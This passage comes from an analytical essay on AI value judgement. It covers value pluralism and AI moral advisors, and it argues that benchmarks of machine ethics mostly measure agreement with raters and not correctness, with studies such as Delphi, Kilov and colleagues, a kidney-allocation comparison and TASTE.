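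He draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who hold that there are many distinct values, that some conflict by nature, and that no common unit or ranking rule settles the conflicts. Truthfulness may require Ana to tell a friend that his story is dull, and kindness may require her not to. Both of these claims may be true, whereas if two of her beliefs about geography conflicted, she would know that one was false. If she tells him, she still has reason to regret being unkind, and may apologise. So if pluralists are right, a model can't discard one of two conflicting values as an error, or infer the missing truths about value from those it already has.

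This argument is convincing about some ways of weighing values against each other, but it covers less than it may seem to. "In light of truthfulness, Ana ought to tell him" doesn't contradict "In light of kindness, she ought not to", and a model could learn many such claims without inconsistency. Likewise, the ending may be good for its restraint and bad for its evasion. A model may be unable to infer how much each consideration matters to the overall verdict, which is exactly what Ana and Ben disagree about. Pluralists can also accept that similar cases call for similar verdicts. When Ben reminded Ana of two other stories she had condemned for skipping a scene, he needed her verdicts to be consistent only about a few stories, without a system that covered all values.

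Queloz allows that models may find other ways to get beyond their training data. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* suggests one. It accepts Berlin's pluralism but doesn't conclude from this that machines can't acquire good judgement. People learn to handle conflicting values through experience and correction, and acquire practical knowledge that they can't write down as rules. A machine that can adapt to conflicting signals and repeated correction may acquire something that works in the same way. This seems the best reply to Queloz, because people have no complete system of values either, and some still become good judges. But somebody has to do the correcting, and a system corrected by the raters might judge endings very differently from one corrected by Ana.

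Queloz also argues that some decisions belong to the person who has to act. Suppose Ana is writing her own story, and an advisor that knows everything she values tells her that she should end it before the brother's return. She still has to decide whether to do it. Even if she made it a rule always to follow the advisor, she would have to decide how and when to carry out its advice. If two endings are each better in some respects and neither is better overall, her choice may depend on what matters most to her, which Queloz thinks only she can discover.

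This explains how Ana could accept the advisor's verdict and still end her story differently. She agrees with the advisor about which ending the considerations favour and only decides to write another, so the explanation doesn't allow her to reject a verdict and call it correct.

Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, held that this argument counts against advisors built around a particular user's values and in favour of general ones, though one might expect the reverse. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, agreed that it counts against personalising advisors but argued that it limits general ones as well. He has also worried that someone with more power than the user could use a personalised advisor to manipulate her. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*,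 replied that his own design would rule out interference by third parties if developers kept to it. If they didn't, Ana might come to accept the system's verdicts on twenty-one of the thirty endings for reasons unrelated to the endings.

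## What tests of AI value judgement measure, 2021–2026

Most published tests of AI value judgement count how often a system agrees with crowd workers, experts or a majority of respondents, much as Ana counted how often she came to agree with the system's verdicts. Researchers often report this agreement as "accuracy", which suggests that the human verdicts were correct.

### Delphi and the answer key

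In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, an early attempt to teach a language model to give moral verdicts. They compared its answers with those of crowd workers. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues grant that Delphi modelled common moral intuitions well but deny that this amounts to moral competence. They imagine a system that perfectly predicts how people answer arithmetic questions. It would repeat the common mistake that dividing a number always makes it smaller, and would still score full marks on a test of agreement with people's answers.

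We can check an answer in arithmetic by doing the calculation, but most tests of moral judgement only compare a model's answers with people's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that 52 of the 69 papers they surveyed scored models against some reference, such as the verdicts of crowd workers or experts. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, regardless of whether it matched the reference.

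### A hundred endings and ten raters

Suppose ten people rate the endings of 100 stories, and for every ending six say "bad" and four say "good". A developer uses the majority answer as the label. A model that always gives the majority answer scores 100 per cent, while the average rater scores 60. The developer could announce that the model judges endings far better than people do, although the marking used nothing except those same people's verdicts. A program that printed "bad" every time, without reading a word, would also score 100 per cent. (Mixing the labels would defeat that program, but not a model that has learned what most raters say.)

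Now suppose that there is an independent standard for endings, and that by this standard the minority is right about 30 of the 100.

| Judge | Score against the majority label | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the majority | 100% | 70% |
| Average rater | 60% | 54% |
| Judge who is never wrong | 70% | 100% |

The perfect judge scores lower than the model on the test, and she loses marks only on the thirty endings about which she could have taught the majority something.

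High scores have misled people in other cases too. Kilov and colleagues report that in 2022 Albrecht and colleagues found that language models with "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets made basic moral errors that people rarely make. Albrecht's team could also reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

Agreement can still be evidence of correctness. If raters judge independently and each is right more often than not, their majority tends to do better than any one of them. But a six–four split is equally likely whether each rater is right 40 or 60 per cent of the time. The developer therefore needs a reason to trust the raters that is independent of the vote count. Hume looked for one in a critic's practice and freedom from prejudice.

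A majority may not even hold a consistent view. Snoswell and colleagues point out that combining many people's judgements can produce inconsistent results. Suppose three readers agree that an ending is bad if it skips the hardest scene and skipping that scene would be a fault, and not otherwise:

| | Does it skip the scene? | Would skipping be a fault? | Is the ending bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
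| Reader B | Yes | No | No |
| Reader C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reader is consistent, but a model that matched the majority on all three questions would score 100 per cent with answers that contradict the rule every reader accepts.

### Whether ethics can have a benchmark

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark is a dataset together with a metric for comparing models on a task. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that asks people whom a driverless car should spare when it can't avoid an accident. Scoring a car's software by how closely its choices match the players' choices would measure agreement with what people say they want, which doesn't establish what the car ought to do. Moral dilemmas are also a poor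 source of right answers because philosophers design them to bring out conflicts between moral theories.

LaCroix and Luccioni's broader argument comes from metaethics. A benchmark needs a ground truth, so anyone who claims to measure how ethical a system is has assumed that moral facts exist, which Ayer, Mackie and many other philosophers have denied. They add that even if moral facts exist, rare situations that no dataset covers keep arising, and mistakes in them can do serious harm. They would rather researchers talked about values than about ethics, because researchers would then have to say whose values they mean.

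They consider the objection that a moral benchmark may not need moral facts, since a vision system can learn to tell unicorns from horses even though unicorns don't exist. They reply that the comparison fails because the pictures of unicorns are real.

Quasi-realists can object more convincingly that a benchmark presupposes moral verdicts, not moral realism. Blackburn can call cruelty wrong without believing in the realist's moral facts, so he could put that verdict in an answer key and mark a model wrong for approving of cruelty. He would be making a moral judgement, but he wouldn't need a realist theory of what such judgements are. The point about rare situations is also weaker than it looks, because we could still learn something from a bad score, even though a good one can't guarantee good conduct everywhere.

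Marking against a key does apply a correctness norm, but anyone who rejects a verdict in the key must reject the marks based on it. If Ben writes the key for endings, Ana has to think that a model with full marks is wrong about the story of the lost brother. Hardly anyone would object to a key that condemned cruelty for fun, so a test limited to such cases could be useful. LaCroix and Luccioni are right that a company misleads its customers if it advertises a high score on contested questions as proof that its product is ethical.

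### Marking the reasons as well

Snoswell and colleagues agree that, except in extreme cases, there is no moral ground truth to mark against. They propose that we ask models to be reasonable, as we ask of each other. A reasonable judge reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Ana could say all this of Ben while thinking him wrong about the ending, so a test of reasonableness isn't a test of correctness. Somebody also has to decide which verdicts are acceptable. Reasons are hard to test because a model may produce a good justification that had nothing to do with its verdict, and none of the 69 papers checked for this.

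Kilov and colleagues tried to test the steps that lead to a verdict. They gave six language models twelve moral cases from earlier research and asked them to pick out the morally relevant features of each case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Members of the public did the same, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and said which was better at each step.

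The judges rated no model significantly below the human answers on any step. GPT-4o did best, beating the human answers on four of the five steps. For picking out relevant features, the published estimates imply that judges would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 53 per cent.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new cases without morally loaded language and buried the important features among irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figure fell to about 41 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V3 model were also significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered, while the other three models did about as well as people. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The contrast between the experiments is still a reason for caution about ready-made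 cases, because whoever writes one has already decided which facts are worth mentioning.

The second experiment included answers from professional philosophers specialising in ethics, and the judges rated them no better than the public's answers on any step. Perhaps the philosophers were no better, or perhaps the judges couldn't recognise better answers. The experiment can't show which, because it measured quality only by the judges' preferences. Agreement among the judges was also modest. On average, about 73 per cent of them chose the more popular answer in a pair, but if eight people chose at random, the more popular answer would still get about 64 per cent of the votes. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in writing style may also have swayed the judges.

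Dillion and colleagues (2025) were careful to claim only perceived expertise in their title, *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*. Snoswell and colleagues describe the study as a comparative moral Turing test, in which people assess how good a piece of moral reasoning seems instead of guessing whether a machine wrote it. It is one of several studies in which people rated models' answers at least as highly as human ones in particular contexts. These ratings matter for predicting whose advice people will take. But a letter advising someone how to break a promise gently may be thoughtful, well organised and kind, and impress most readers, even if the writer should have advised keeping the promise.

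### Deciding where people are undecided

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared language models with people on choices that earlier researchers had devised between two patients who need the same kidney. The patients differ in traits such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When one patient had the advantage in every respect, more than 90 per cent of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When the considerations conflicted and people disagreed, most models often favoured the patient most people had rejected.

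The models were also much more consistent in their choices than people were. Across fourteen such choices, about 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority. When the researchers asked each model the same questions sixty times, 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of its answers differed from its usual choice. When the researchers then added the option of flipping a coin, people used it fairly often but the models rarely did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

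The models may not have been doing anything wrong. Much of the variation in the human answers comes from disagreement between people, and one person asked sixty times might answer as consistently as a model. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a system in use would answer the same sort of question repeatedly, so its answers should reflect the spread of public opinion. That is a good reason if the system's job is to represent the public, but it doesn't follow that a coin flip was the correct answer in any given case. People may disagree because the question has no determinate answer, as Gamester allows, or because it is hard and some of them get it wrong.

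The researchers also trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people, then tested them on other choices by the same people. The best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 per cent. A decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of questions about their features, reached 78 per cent. Nobody would say that the decision tree has a view about who should live, so predicting these verdicts isn't enough to show that a system makes good ones. When the training data included coin flips, the models learned to flip coins too, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

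### When people follow the machine

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, studied influence in the other direction, from AI to people. They recruited 165 people to answer eighteen moral dilemmas, most of whom heard other answers before giving their own. On twelve of the dilemmas, those answers were scripted to contradict a control group's judgements. One group heard them from six actors on a video call. Two other groups heard them from a synthetic voice that they took to be an AI, though a person was playing recorded messages. For one of these two groups, the voice also gave a sentence or two of reasons, such as minimising harm.

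The machine voice that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and the voice that gave none influenced them much less. Among people who faced the human majority, spoken answers differed from private written ones 56 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent among those who heard the machine's reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the machine's reasons changed people's views, while the majority mainly changed what they said aloud.

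That is plausible, but the evidence has gaps. The actors gave no reasons, so the study can't show whether a machine's reasons are more persuasive than a person's. A non-significant difference between two groups of about forty people doesn't prove that the influences were equal. The measure of conformity is also puzzling. The article describes it as distance from answers derived from the control group, with a low score meaning more conformity. But the scripted answers contradicted the control group's, so a low score should mean less conformity.

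Even with a better measure, the study would test influence, not correctness. The researchers chose the scripted answers because participants were likely to reject them, and a participant who adopted one may have heard a good argument or may simply have given way. Ana was similarly unsure whether the system had persuaded her about an ending or worn her down.

A model's influence on people can also distort a test of agreement. In *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, Prewitt (2024) warns that if people defer to a model, its scores will rise even if its judgement doesn't improve. In the earlier example, a model that labels all 100 endings "good" scores zero against the majority label. If two of the six people who said "bad" about each ending now defer to the model, the majority becomes six to four for "good", and the model scores 100 per cent without changing any answers.

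Prewitt thinks that asking ordinary users how well a model judges begs the question, because users are fallible, and that asking supposedly wise people begs it in another way. He concludes that efforts to measure AI value judgement will never tell us anything worth taking seriously. That conclusion is too strong, because a magazine that wants to know which endings its readers will enjoy can use a test of how often a model agrees with them. It can limit readers' deference to the model by collecting their verdicts before they see the model's. But Prewitt is right that a rising score may mean only that people have started to judge as the model does.

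### Models as critics, and models taught by experts

Some writers have suggested that a language model could serve as one of Hume's true judges, because it has read more than any critic, can compare works from many periods and has no friends among the authors. One objection is that it may feel nothing when it reads, while Hume's critics judge by what they feel. Defenders answer that a model has learned from the recorded responses of people who did feel something. This would make it a useful guide to which books critics have admired. But someone who reports the critics' joint verdict hasn't added her own, and the same seems true of a model.

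It isn't clear that models report the right people's verdicts. According to *Can Machines Learn Taste?* (2026), most of a model's training text is ordinary writing from the web, and training on raters' choices then favours agreeable answers, so the model's judgements end up far from those of Hume's few qualified critics. The essay also describes the Paris Salon jury that rejected the Impressionists as a panel of qualified critics. A model trained to match that jury would have rejected them too and scored highly for doing so.

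Some companies now try to collect better verdicts. AI Engineer's *Taste Labs* describes a firm of that name that sells AI developers data on experts' preferences, beginning with design. This Week in Startups' *Why AI has no taste and how to fix it* (2026) reports that its founder, Thais Castello Branco, raised $18.5 million in seed funding. Amplify Partners, an investor, says the firm starts with people vetted for strong aesthetic judgement and lets them nominate others. This method is open to the same charge of circularity that Hume faced. The network can efficiently spread the taste of its first members, so the data depend heavily on who chose those members and how.

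*Can Machines Learn Taste?* quotes Castello Branco's definition of taste as "the bar of quality in the absence of correctness". Her approach, as AI Engineer describes it, still leaves some room for correctness. If two designers disagree about whether the parts of a page line up, one of them may have found an error. If one prefers a minimalist page and the other a crowded one, both preferences may be legitimate, and she wants the data to preserve the difference. In her talk *Ending AI Slop* (2026), she explains how to turn the features of a company's brand into tasks that a program can grade. A model trained this way can be right or wrong about whether a page fits the brand, which is a separate question from whether the brand looks good.

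*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured a more specialised kind of expert taste by testing whether language models could predict which of two proposed experiments an AI safety researcher would prefer. The ten researchers who scored the proposals agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time at first, about as often as they would by chance. After they talked in pairs, agreement was 49 per cent overall, but 68 per cent among judgements that a researcher then held with strong confidence.

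For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the confident researcher 60 per cent of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but they measure only agreement with the confident researcher. Leaving out close calls makes the test cleaner, although a second opinion would be most useful on those. Somebody could at least carry out both research proposals and compare the results, whereas Ana and Ben have no experiment to run on their ending.

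One of the *TASTE* results does reveal mistakes without relying on anyone's preferences. When the researchers swapped the order of two proposals, the probability a model assigned to one of them being preferred changed by up to 25 percentage points. A proposal doesn't get better by coming first, so if a model changes its choice when the order changes, at least one of its answers is wrong. Other researchers look for similar inconsistencies. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for transitivity, which requires a model that ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above fairness to also rank honesty above fairness. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tests whether details that shouldn't matter affect a model's moral judgements, though someone must first judge which details shouldn't matter.

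Ana could run such a test by giving the system the same story twice with the author's name changed. If it called the ending good once and bad once, she would know that one verdict was wrong, but not which one. She would learn very little from matching verdicts, because the program that prints "bad" for every story would also pass.
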